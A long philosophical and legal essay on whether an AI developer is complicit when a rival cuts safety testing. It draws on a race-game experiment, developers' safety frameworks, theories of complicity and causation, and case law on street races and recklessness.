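Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave under this kind of pressure. They paired participants and had each choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player 1 step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it also raised that player's risk of a setback, which could happen only if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players could not plan for the last one.

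Both hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those who faced 60%, and a separate measure of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe if the opponent's last move had been unsafe, with odds about 1.8 times as high as after a safe move in the fullest statistical analysis (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002).

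The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose unsafe, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When the player had just chosen unsafe and the rival had chosen safe, the estimated effect of being ahead was slightly in the opposite direction.

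The experiment offers limited evidence about companies. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody put outsiders at risk. The participants were individuals playing a short game, without boards, safety teams or regulators.

The experiment suggests that people respond to an opponent's carelessness more reliably than to an opponent's lead. This matters in the three-firm case because Alder's model may be safe. The experiment would give some reason to expect Birch to skip its tests if it had watched Alder do so, but much less if it had only watched a careful Alder do well. However, real companies see a rival's release more clearly than the testing behind it, and may assume the rival was careless.

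Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated the game with four strategies. When selection strongly favoured the more successful ones, players who were always unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, players who began unsafe and then responded to the opponent did best, and at 90%, those who began safe and then responded. Each player in the simulation again bears its own risk. A company bears only part of the damage its model might do to the public, so its incentives may be closer to the 10% case than the total danger would suggest.

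### Lowering the standard of caution

Developers publish safety frameworks that set out which safeguards they will require as their models become more dangerous. Some frameworks make a company's safeguards depend on what its competitors do, so a careless rival can lead the company to loosen its own.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a clause of this kind. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to them, and publicly announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

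OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when it classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). But Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had begun to revise the framework, so the 2025 clause may not remain.

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier policy had committed the company to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, whatever other developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, confirms that Anthropic dropped this commitment, but notes that it did not lower any safeguard already in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive, who told *TIME*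 that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps this approach. It lists what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its stated worry is that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. In October it was still updating the list of safety goals the policy requires, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

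An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Commitment in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
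| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can show that they contain the risk | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but "not necessarily delay" |

None of these requires a delay when competitors are close together and one of them is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic may still pause in that situation and says it would strongly consider doing so. Since version 3.1 in April, its policy has stated explicitly that the company is free to pause.

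If Birch had adopted the same policy, Alder could release Birch from its duty to delay either by catching up, which would end Birch's significant lead, or by neglecting its own safeguards, since not all of Birch's competitors would then be containing the risk. Alder would not have to persuade or even contact Birch, because under Birch's own rules the duty depends on what its competitors do.

The same clauses also let a careful company raise the standard. If every other leading developer had strong safeguards, Anthropic would have to match them or wait. Alder's conduct can therefore tighten Birch's restraints as well as loosen them, and Alder can foresee which effect it will have.

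### Reasons, fears and helping someone do wrong

Supplying a rival with the means to scale fits Lepora and Goodin's account best. If Birch uses Alder's method in its larger training run, Alder has advanced Birch's plan in much the same way as a shopkeeper who sells a gang its drill. But the shopkeeper knew what the drill was for, whereas a developer that publishes a method offers it to everyone, and most readers may use it responsibly. The method also helps Birch train the model, not cut the testing, and the training might not have been wrong if Birch had tested the model properly.

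Giving someone a reason to act can also be a way of helping them do wrong, though this is less obvious. Suppose a geologist publishes evidence that there is gold in a valley, and a mining company digs there without propping up its tunnels. The geologist gave the company a reason to mine, but not a reason to leave out the props. Suppose instead that the owner of a neighbouring mine leaves out his props, makes a fortune and lets everyone see that no inspector objected. He has given the company a reason to leave out its props, which is what makes its mining wrong.

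Alder is like the geologist if it shows only that a new kind of model works or sells. It is more like the neighbour if it shows that a developer can skip testing and still profit. In that case its example could contribute to Birch's recklessness much as advice would, although an example, unlike most advice, often isn't addressed to anyone.

Fear is even harder to treat as a contribution. Alder's success frightens Birch, but we don't ordinarily describe frightening someone as helping them. Lepora and Goodin avoid this difficulty by counting inducement as well as help, but their account then seems to include too much.

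If a cyclist wins every race by training hard and never doping, some of his rivals may start doping because they can't otherwise keep up. Few people would call him complicit, even if he saw this coming. The charge would be much more plausible if he had won by doping, because he would have created the pressure by committing the same kind of wrong as his rivals, and could relieve it by giving up something he had no right to do. A clean champion could relieve it only by riding worse than he is entitled to. The amount of pressure cannot explain the difference, since a clean champion may be just as hard to catch.

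On this view, a carefully tested release by Alder does not contribute to Birch's recklessness in the sense complicity requires, even though it prompted Birch's decision, but a release for which Alder skipped its own tests could. A defender of Lepora and Goodin might say that the careful Alder is complicit but has an excellent justification. Every honest business would then have to justify outdoing a competitor who then turned to fraud, which is hard to accept. The distinction between the two releases doesn't depend on the legal idea that a free choice breaks a causal chain, since the doper's rivals choose freely too.

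The careful Alder can still be criticized. Doping mainly harms the riders, but a badly tested model may harm people outside the competition. If Alder could have waited a month with little loss to itself, and knew that waiting would prevent a dangerous release, it may have been wrong not to wait. But that would be a failure of its own care for the public, and calling it complicity adds nothing.

Lowering the standard raises a different problem, because a rival's carelessness can sometimes justify what would otherwise be reckless. Suppose Alder has already released a model that anyone can use to break into computer networks. If Birch then releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards than it had planned, it may add very little to the danger. Birch's decision might not be reckless, in which case Alder would have no wrong to be complicit in, though it would be responsible as a principal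 for its own release.

This justification works mainly for misuse, because criminals can turn to whichever model is least protected. It does not work for the risk that Birch loses control of its own model, because Alder's carelessness does not reduce that risk. If Birch cites Alder's conduct as grounds for cutting tests for that risk, it still acts wrongly, and Alder has contributed to the wrong by weakening a restraint on Birch.

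### Rating four acts by Alder

The table applies some of Lepora and Goodin's scales to four things Alder might do before Birch cuts its testing and enlarges its training run. The ratings are illustrative because they rest on invented details, and other assumptions would change them.

| What Alder does | Centrality | Proximity | Can Alder reverse it? | Foresight of Birch's wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
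| Publishes a method that Birch later uses in the larger run (means) | Medium | Low | No | Low |
| Announces that a costly technique works, but keeps the method secret (reasons) | Low | Low | No | Low |
| Releases a well-tested model that makes Birch hurry (pressure) | High | High | Partly, by withdrawing the model | High |
| Publicly cuts its own tests to five weeks, which Birch cites when it does the same (standard) | Medium | High | Yes, by restoring the tests | High |

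The published method gets a medium rating for centrality because Birch might have found another way to train a larger model. Proximity is low for the first two acts because months of work and many decisions separate them from the cut in testing. The last two acts lead to the cut almost directly. Irreversibility counts against a contributor, so it makes the published method somewhat worse than its low proximity suggests. The table leaves out planning and shared purpose because Alder has no part in them in any row.

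The well-tested release scores highest on centrality and joint highest on proximity and foresight, although it has the weakest claim to be a contribution of the right kind. The scales measure how much an act contributed, but we must first decide whether it contributed at all. If the clean cyclist's case is a good guide, the release (third row) doesn't count as a contribution, and the public cut in testing becomes the most serious of the four acts. The cut's medium rating for centrality assumes that Birch might have found some other excuse for testing less.

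## Contributions that may make no difference

Alder's managers have an obvious reply to a charge of complicity: Birch would have scaled anyway. To see how much this reply can achieve, suppose that Alder released its model without finishing its own tests. It then cannot compare itself to the clean cyclist, who put pressure on his rivals only by riding well. Its defence has four premises:

1. If Alder had not released its model, Birch would still have cut its testing and enlarged its training run.
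2. If Birch would have done so anyway, the release made no difference to Birch's decision.
3. An act that makes no difference to a wrong does not contribute to it.
4. A company that neither contributes to a wrong nor intends to take part in it is not complicit in it.

If all four premises are true, Alder is not complicit. Kutz could accept the last one because his Complicity Principle rests on intention, and Lepora and Goodin could accept it because their account rests on contribution. The dispute is about the other three.

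"Anyway" can mean several things. Alder might mean that its release did not affect whether Birch cut its testing, because Birch's investors were already demanding a faster schedule. It might mean that the release did not affect how soon or how much Birch cut. Or it might mean that if Alder had held back, some other company would have released a similar model and put Birch under the same pressure.

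A defence that concerns only whether Birch would cut is not enough to support the second premise, because timing also matters. A builder who was always going to skip a safety inspection may skip it two months sooner because a competitor has finished early, which puts the people in the building at risk for two extra months. Someone who appeals to a replacement, by contrast, accepts that Alder's release influenced Birch but claims that someone else would have had the same influence.

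### The but-for test and the NESS test

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The test works well unless the outcome is overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed. In an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Since he would have died even if one of them had not fired, by the but-for test neither of them caused his death.

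Legal theorists devised the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") for such cases. *Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007) traces the idea to J. L. Mackie, H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and Richard Wright. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it. X's shot, together with the man's position and lack of armour, was enough to kill him, and his position and lack of armour would not have killed him without the shot. Y's shot is not in this set, so X's shot is a cause even though Y fired too. By the same reasoning, Y's shot is also a cause.

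Suppose Birch's board has resolved to cut testing if a rival releases a strong model or if revenue falls for two quarters. Alder then releases a strong model, and Birch's revenue falls for two quarters. Under the but-for test, Alder's release did not cause the cut, because the fall in revenue would have led to it anyway. Under the NESS test, the release was a cause, because the release and the board's resolution were together enough to bring about the cut without the fall in revenue. A third company that had a similar model ready but never released it did not cause the cut under either test.

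Real boards seldom follow such simple rules. Kutz points out that deliberation is hard to observe and predict, and that often we can say only that someone's encouragement made an act more likely. If Alder's release made the cut 93% likely, then strictly speaking no set of conditions was sufficient for it, so the NESS test cannot be applied. Company emails might show which considerations influenced Birch's managers, but not that those considerations made the decision inevitable.

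### Small shares and willing replacements

Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Few people would accept the same excuse from a hired killer, but Glover thinks it is hard to refute if we judge acts mainly by their consequences.

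Glover first deals with acts that make only a small difference. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every plate, and they leave satisfied that none of them has noticeably harmed any villager. The villagers are just as hungry as after the first raid. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, we should count each act as a fraction of the harm the acts do together, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

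This reasoning does not apply to outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as elections, where a vote has no effect unless it changes who wins. Birch's decision has features of both kinds. The number of weeks of testing is a matter of degree, so if rivals' releases shorten it week by week, each release can count for its share of the reduction. Whether to release an untested model at all is more like an election, so Alder has to consider the chance that its own act will change the decision.

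Parfit warns against dismissing a chance of harm merely because it is small. A nuclear engineer might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people. The warning applies to AI developers if a badly tested model could harm many people.

Parfit gives more support to Alder's appeal to a replacement. In one of his examples, a hundred miners are trapped, and a lift will save them if four people stand on a platform. I could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take my place, and elsewhere I could save ten people on my own. I should obviously save the ten. Parfit generalises that an act benefits people only if they would otherwise have been worse off, and harms them only if they would otherwise have been better off. By this standard, if another company is certain to put exactly the same pressure on Birch, Alder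 harms nobody by releasing its model.

The same standard implies that neither X nor Y harms the man they shoot. Parfit therefore adds that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He includes only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this limit, he says, we could add Fred Astaire to the group, since the man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently.

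This limit also excludes Alder. Birch could have prevented its own reckless decision by deciding otherwise, so the smallest group consists of Birch alone. The same is true whenever a principal freely chooses to do wrong. Parfit's principle is useful when the acts of several principals combine, as the release of the three companies' models may combine to produce the total danger, but it does not explain how anyone becomes complicit in someone else's decision.

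### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a voter who thinks of her vote as real progress towards electing Hillary Clinton, without thinking that it will make a difference to the result. If pressed, the voter may fall back on other justifications, such as her duty as a citizen. Nefsky thinks the voter's original view was right.

On Nefsky's account, an act can help to bring about an outcome without making the difference between that outcome and another, so long as the act is not superfluous. Roughly, this means that the act could play a part in causing the outcome and that, when the person acts, the outcome could still fail to occur partly because there are too few acts of that kind. A vote cast while the election is open meets this condition, unlike one posted after the count.

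If, before Alder's release, Birch was 90% likely to cut its testing, there was still a chance that it would keep to twelve weeks, partly because it felt too little pressure to cut. The release was therefore not superfluous. It would have been superfluous if Birch's board had irrevocably decided on the cut a week earlier.

In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo identifies the assumption that Nefsky rejects: that an act that makes no difference can do nothing useful towards an outcome. Even without that assumption, it may still be unclear why it matters that an act helped if the victims would have fared the same without it. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants helping to provide a reason to act. It is less serious for a theory of complicity, which has to identify who was involved in a wrong as well as who could have prevented it. Nefsky's account could show that Alder was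 involved without showing that anyone would have been safer if Alder had held back.

### Gardner and Kutz on causation

In 2007 John Gardner and Christopher Kutz published opposing papers on whether an accomplice has to make a causal difference. Gardner's *Complicity and Causality* (2007) begins with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a brave person may have to let the lie come into the world but should not let it come through him. Gardner argues that a wrong cannot come through someone who did nothing to bring it about. He holds that principals and accomplices both make a difference, and that an accomplice does so by influencing what the principal does.

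The hard cases for Gardner involve help that the principal didn't need. A burglar uses tools I lent her, but would have got in without them. Gardner agrees with English law that I am complicit only if I actually helped. Because she used the tools, I contributed to the burglary, even though there would have been a burglary without me. If she had left them in the car, I would have tried to help her and failed.

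Gardner explains this with the example of an arms dealer who says someone else would have made the sale. The dealer treats his own deals and his competitors' as interchangeable, so that the deal he prevented cancels out the one he made. Gardner replies that the dealer has to answer for his own deals in a way he does not for other people's. The dealer may cite his competitors' deals to justify his own only if he traded in order to prevent theirs, and arms dealers who use this excuse rarely traded for that reason. Gardner thinks the same is true of the person who lent the tools.

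Kutz replies that this stretches the idea of making a difference. If I give a murderer a red shirt to replace his green one, a man in red commits the murder, but I have had no effect on the killing. He argues that complicity requires only that the help could have contributed.

One of Kutz's examples is *Larkin v. Police*, a New Zealand case from 1987. Larkin overheard some men at a party planning to rob a liquor store, and went to keep watch outside it without telling them. When the police came, someone else shouted a warning and Larkin ran. The court found that he had arrived after the burglary was over, so he was not an accomplice. Kutz argues that Larkin would have been an accomplice if he had arrived in time, even though the burglars didn't know he was there and his presence made no difference to them.

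Another example is an 1894 Alabama case about a judge named Tally, whose brothers-in-law had set out to kill a man named Ross. A relative of Ross's telegraphed a warning, but Tally asked the telegraph operator not to deliver it, and Ross was killed. Nobody could prove that the warning would have saved Ross, but the court held that it was enough that Tally's help had deprived him of "a single chance of life". Kutz agrees that Tally was an accomplice, but denies that removing one possible escape counts as causing the death if Ross might not have used it.

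Kutz's main concern was the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda after 2001 defending the harsh interrogation of detainees. The abuses might well have happened without the memoranda. Kutz thinks the lawyers were complicit anyway, since they gave encouragement and legal cover that could have made a difference.

Tally wanted Ross dead, and Larkin wanted the burglars to escape. Kutz argues that the lawyers, too, meant to encourage what the government was doing. He says that cases of complicity share a feature, the accomplice's state of mind, which is directed at both the accomplice's own act and the principal's. This helps explain why unnecessary help can be enough for complicity. The helper has sided with the wrongdoer, and it is partly luck that the wrongdoer did not need the help.

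Alder has not sided with Birch, so its case supports Gardner's view. Without that purpose, a merely possible contribution is too weak a link to make Alder complicit. If it were enough, every company whose product might have worried Birch's managers would be complicit, including companies whose products they never noticed. A critic of Alder therefore needs evidence that the release influenced Birch's decision.

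The critic does not need to show that Birch would otherwise have kept to twelve weeks. Alder's release may have influenced Birch even if Birch would have cut its testing anyway, just as the borrowed tools in Gardner's example helped a burglar who would have got in anyway. Kutz's shirt example is still a useful warning, because Alder could change many details of Birch's decision that have no moral importance, such as the wording of the announcement. A change counts if it affects the risk to other people, which is what makes the decision wrong. Leading Birch to cut its testing sooner can affect that risk.

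### A numerical example

Suppose, using invented figures, that Birch has a 90% chance of cutting its testing, and that Alder's release raises this to 93% and brings any cut forward by two months. Each month in which Birch sells badly tested models adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would kill 100,000 people, which is 10 expected deaths. If Birch makes the cut, the danger will last 14 months with Alder's release and 12 months without it, because a law requiring proper testing will end it on a fixed date.

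- Without the release, the expected harm is 0.90 × 12 × 10 = 108 deaths.
- With the release, it is 0.93 × 14 × 10 = 130.2 deaths.

The release adds 22.2 expected deaths. Of these, 0.90 × 2 × 10 = 18 come from hastening a cut that Birch would have made anyway, and 0.03 × 14 × 10 = 4.2 come from the chance of causing a cut that Birch would not otherwise have made. More than four-fifths of the added harm therefore comes from the cut happening sooner. If Birch had been certain to cut its testing with or without the release, Alder would still have added 2 × 10 = 20 expected deaths by hastening the cut. Alder could therefore be right that Birch would have cut its testing anyway and still be responsible for most of the added harm.

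The result depends on the fixed end date. If each badly tested model stayed on sale for 12 months no matter when it was released, an earlier cut would move the dangerous period without lengthening it. The release would then add only 0.03 × 12 × 10 = 3.6 expected deaths, plus whatever the public lost by having two fewer months to prepare.

If Birch does cut its testing, and we assume that the release could not have made it more careful, there is only about a 3 in 93 chance that it would never have made the cut without Alder. A court applying the but-for test on the balance of probabilities would therefore find that Alder probably did not cause Birch to cut its testing, but it could still find that Alder caused the cut to come two months early.

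Alder's contribution is about 17% on Lepora and Goodin's percentage scale, since the release accounts for 22.2 of the 130.2 expected deaths. Alder therefore has much less to answer for than Birch, but more than the rise from 90% to 93% would suggest.

### When Cedar would replace Alder

In the original case, Cedar enters the market only after Birch has cut its testing. In a variant, Cedar already has a model as strong as Alder's and will release it on the same day if Alder holds back. If Cedar's release would affect Birch exactly as Alder's would, the harm that Alder adds shrinks in proportion to the chance that Cedar would release its model.

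| Chance that Cedar would replace Alder | Expected deaths added by Alder's release |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.2 |
| 50% | 11.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 100% | 0 |

The tests now give different answers. When Cedar is certain to step in, the but-for test clears Alder completely, even on timing, and so does any comparison of expected harm. The NESS test gives the same answer as before. If Alder's release was part of a set of actual conditions sufficient for Birch's decision, it was a cause, and Cedar's unreleased model was not. Nefsky's account probably still counts the release as helping, because even if one of the two companies releases, there is a 7% chance that Birch will keep to its twelve weeks, perhaps for lack of further pressure.

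It makes sense to keep both answers, because they concern different things. A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery even if the gang had another driver waiting round the corner. The second driver's presence shows only that the first could not have prevented the robbery by staying out of it. Similarly, if another developer were certain to take Alder's place, Alder would still be involved in Birch's decision, but it would lose one of its strongest reasons to hold back. Gardner would add that Alder can cite Cedar as a justification only if it released its model to keep Cedar from releasing one, and Alder released it to win customers.

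Replacement is also rarely both certain and exact. If Cedar's model would have brought Birch's cut forward by one month instead of two, the expected harm without Alder would be 0.93 × 13 × 10 = 120.9 deaths. Alder would then add 9.3 expected deaths, even though Cedar was certain to step in. Alder may also have helped create the competitor it now cites as its excuse, because Alder's earnings helped draw Cedar into the business.

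### If one company stopped

In 2025, critics of Anthropic and people more sympathetic to its strategy argued online about whether real developers are replaceable in this way. One side held that if Anthropic stopped trying to build artificial general intelligence, the other developers would carry on much as before. A critic replied that hardly any company had ever closed a business worth billions of dollars for ethical reasons, let alone because of a threat of human extinction. If Anthropic did so, the critic argued, the public and employees of the other developers would take the threat more seriously.

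Another participant argued that most of the field follows a few leaders. Many researchers were already experimenting with training models to reason before OpenAI released o1, but only OpenAI's demonstration made everyone invest heavily in the idea. This participant guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, the technology might arrive five to ten years later. That guess is about three companies stopping together, so it is little help in estimating the effect of any one of them. The o1 example also supports both sides, because DeepSeek's quick response suggests that followers depend on leaders for direction but can quickly take a leader's place once they have it.

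A researcher who had stopped working on AI capabilities about ten years earlier admitted having no good estimate of how much difference that had made. The effect of a company's departure should be easier to see, partly because other people would react to it. Glover discusses such reactions in the case of his weapons scientist, who makes the work a little more respectable among his colleagues if he takes the job and a little less so if he refuses on principle. Most people's refusals attract little notice, but Glover thinks that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A leading AI developer is also well known, so its departure could have a similar effect.

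Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice affects how many others make the same choice. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Both cuts in safety testing and restraint could spread among developers in this way. If they do, a comparison that includes only Birch's next decision will underestimate the effect of Alder's release.

Critics of Anthropic also made an argument that did not depend on predicting what others would do. They said that if several people are planning to murder Bob, that does not entitle anyone else to murder him first. Their opponents answered that Bob would live if everyone left him alone, whereas the public may be in danger whether or not one developer stops. They added that a surgeon may risk a dangerous operation on a patient who is already dying. The critics replied that the surgeon needs the patient's consent.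 The argument about Bob is strongest against a developer's own reckless releases, for which it is responsible as a principal rather than an accomplice. It gives less support to the claim that the developer is complicit in a rival's releases, because the people planning to murder Bob need not have influenced one another.

A company that defends itself by saying its contribution makes no difference would have to show that the other developers would scale just as soon and just as carelessly without it. Showing that they would carry on is not enough, because they might do so more slowly, or test for longer with one fewer competitor to fear. A company that justifies its place at the frontier by its good influence on rivals would struggle to make this defence, because it has already said that its actions affect theirs.

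Anthropic's postponed pretraining run may provide some evidence of whether one developer's pace affects the others. If its rivals use the time to test more thoroughly, it will be harder for any leading developer to say that its own pace has no effect. If they don't, the "anyway" defence will gain a little support, though not much, because a company that stopped competing permanently might affect its rivals quite differently.

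## Complicity in recklessness: street races, gunfights and the law

Lawyers usually describe an accomplice as someone who helps another person commit an intended crime, such as a lookout who helps a gang rob a bank. But a reckless person does not intend harm. If Birch rushes a badly tested model to market, it hopes that nobody will get hurt, so there seems to be no intended harm for Alder to help with. This suggests that nobody can be an accomplice to recklessness.

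Defendants have tried this argument. In *Commonwealth v. Roebuck* (2011), a man convicted as an accomplice to third-degree murder, which in Pennsylvania does not require an intention to kill, argued that it was logically impossible to be an accomplice to such a crime. The state's Supreme Court rejected his argument. An older case about a steamer shows why the argument fails.

### The *Mackinac*'s boiler

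The *Mackinac* was carrying several hundred passengers from Pawtucket to Newport, Rhode Island, when its boiler burst, killing many people. Prosecutors charged the captain, George McVay, and the engineer, John Grant, with manslaughter for raising steam in a boiler they knew was corroded and unsafe. They charged George Kelley as an accessory before the fact, meaning someone who procures a crime but is absent when it happens. According to the indictment, Kelley knew the boiler's condition and, at Pawtucket, had told the two men to take the chance.

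Kelley objected that involuntary manslaughter is unplanned by definition, so nobody can incite it in advance. Barrows (1926), in *State v. McVay*, answered that "involuntary" describes the result, not the act. The captain and engineer chose to raise steam, though not to kill anyone, and Kelley could have urged them beforehand to raise it. The court ruled before any trial, so it decided only that the charge made sense, not that Kelley was guilty.

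We therefore have to consider the attitude of an accomplice to recklessness towards the principal's conduct separately from his attitude towards the risk. Kelley, if the charge was true, wanted the crew to raise steam, and he knew that the passengers might die but disregarded the risk. Neither he nor the captain had to want the explosion to be guilty.

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, treats the two attitudes in separate subsections. Under section 2.06(3), people are accomplices if they solicit, aid or try to aid an offence "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating" it. Section 2.06(4) covers offences that consist in causing a result, such as a death. An accomplice in the conduct that caused the result is also an accomplice in the offence if they had the attitude to the result that the offence requires. For reckless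 homicide, consciously disregarding the risk of death is enough.

The Hawaii State Legislature enacted the rule about results in *Liability for conduct of another; complicity with respect to the result* (1972). Its *Commentary on §702-223* gives the example of someone who urges a driver to speed up despite known risks to pedestrians. On a charge of reckless homicide, that person is in the same position as the driver and cannot argue in defence that they encouraged only a traffic offence.

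An investor who presses Birch to cut its testing resembles the person urging the driver on. The investor wants the shorter schedule and disregards the danger, which is all the rule requires. Alder may disregard the danger equally, but it does not want Birch to release sooner. The rule about results applies only to people who are already accomplices in the conduct, so Alder's indifference to the public cannot make up for the fact that it lacks this purpose.

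### Purpose or knowledge?

American judges have disagreed about whether an accomplice must want the principal to succeed. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Peoni had sold counterfeit banknotes in the Bronx to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, held that Peoni was not an accessory to Dorsey's possession of the notes. Hand accepted that Peoni's sale was a step in the chain of causes that led to Dorsey, but wrote that an accessory to a crime must "seek by his action to make it succeed". In Hand's view, once Regno had paid, it made no difference to Peoni what became of the notes.

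Two years later, another federal appeals court took a broader view in *Backun v. United States* (1940). Backun sold stolen silverware in New York to a man he knew would resell it in other states. Judge John Parker reasoned that a seller who knows of the buyer's criminal plan cannot excuse himself by saying that he merely made a sale. Someone who sells a gun knowing that the buyer plans a murder, he wrote, would hardly escape conviction by showing that he charged full price.

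The Model Penal Code follows Hand. Its drafters had proposed treating people who knowingly and substantially facilitate a crime as accomplices, but the Institute rejected the proposal. The Marshall Islands' similar code does include them, according to UNODC's *Section 2.06*.

Among philosophers, Lepora and Goodin side with Parker. Kutz is closer to Hand, but he does not require participants to want the shared act to succeed.

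Even a knowledge standard does not easily cover Alder. Under the Marshall Islands provision, the helper must know that the other person is committing the offence or has the purpose of committing it. Backun's buyer already had his plan, but Birch had not yet decided to cut its testing when Alder released its model. The helper must also have facilitated the offence, and giving Birch more to lose by testing carefully is not the same as making it easier for Birch to be reckless.

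### Races on the road

In *R v Swindall and Osborne* (1846), two men drove their carts furiously along an English road, each egging the other on, and one of the carts ran over and killed a man. Nobody could prove whose cart it was. The judge told the jury that this did not matter, because each driver had encouraged the other. *State v. Youngblut* (Iowa, 1965) cites the case to support the rule that a driver who agrees to race on a city street and races recklessly may be guilty of manslaughter if someone dies as a result.

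The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania was more lenient. A driver named Root accepted another man's challenge to race on a rural highway. They drove at 70 to 90 miles an hour where the limit was 50. As the road narrowed towards a bridge, the other man tried to overtake, hit an oncoming truck head-on and died. A jury convicted Root of involuntary manslaughter, but the court reversed the conviction.

In *Commonwealth v. Root*, Chief Justice Jones (1961) accepted that Root had driven recklessly but held that a homicide conviction requires a more direct cause than a civil claim for damages does. He pointed out that a court in a civil case had treated illegal double parking as the cause of a pedestrian's injury, and that convicting someone of manslaughter for that would be unthinkable. Nothing Root did had forced the other driver to swerve in front of the truck. Justice Eagen dissented because Root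 had helped to create the danger and the attempt to overtake was a natural reaction to it. He also called the race a common enterprise.

The majority gave no weight to the fact that Root had accepted the challenge to race. Complicity would have been a difficult basis for the conviction anyway. A driver who accidentally kills only himself has not committed manslaughter, so there was no principal whose manslaughter Root could have aided.

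The same difficulty arose in Iowa, where Michael McFadden and an acquaintance, Matthew Sulgrove, raced along a street in Des Moines in April 1980. The court described no prior arrangement between them. Sulgrove came up fast behind McFadden, who kept moving across to block him. A witness then saw them side by side at an estimated 70 to 75 miles an hour, where the limit was 40. Sulgrove lost control and hit an oncoming car, killing himself and a six-year-old passenger, Faith Ellis. McFadden's car did not touch either of the others.

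The trial judge found McFadden guilty of involuntary manslaughter in the deaths of Sulgrove and Faith Ellis on three grounds: he had aided Sulgrove's crime, he had taken part with Sulgrove in a joint crime, and his own reckless racing had caused the deaths. In *State v. McFadden*, Justice Allbee (1982) noted that the first two grounds require a crime by Sulgrove, who could not have committed manslaughter against himself. The Iowa Supreme Court therefore upheld both convictions on the third ground and did not need to decide whether McFadden was an accomplice in Ellis's death.

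McFadden argued that Sulgrove had been driving recklessly before they met. The court replied that the evidence allowed the trial judge to find that Sulgrove drove faster and more recklessly once he was competing. It also rejected Pennsylvania's stricter causal test. Only one other drag-racing manslaughter case the court had studied used a test that strict. Allbee thought defendants were protected enough by the requirements that they had been reckless and that the death was foreseeable.

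The recklessness requirement matters most for Alder. If McFadden had kept to the speed limit while Sulgrove sped past to impress him, this reasoning would not have made McFadden guilty, even if he had foreseen the crash. Nor would it apply to Alder if Alder had tested its model properly, though it could if Alder had skipped its own tests and someone had died as a result of Birch's haste.

### Gunfights with a bystander

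In *People v. Russell* (1998), New York's highest court had to decide whether people shooting at each other can be accomplices. On 17 December 1992, Shamel Burroughs met Jermaine Russell and Khary Bekka on an open thoroughfare in a Brooklyn housing project, and Burroughs began exchanging fire with Russell and Bekka. A stray bullet killed Patrick Daly, a school principal who was looking for a child who had left school. Ballistics tests could not show who had fired the bullet. Juries convicted all three men of depraved indifference murder, which under New York law was an extreme form of reckless killing.

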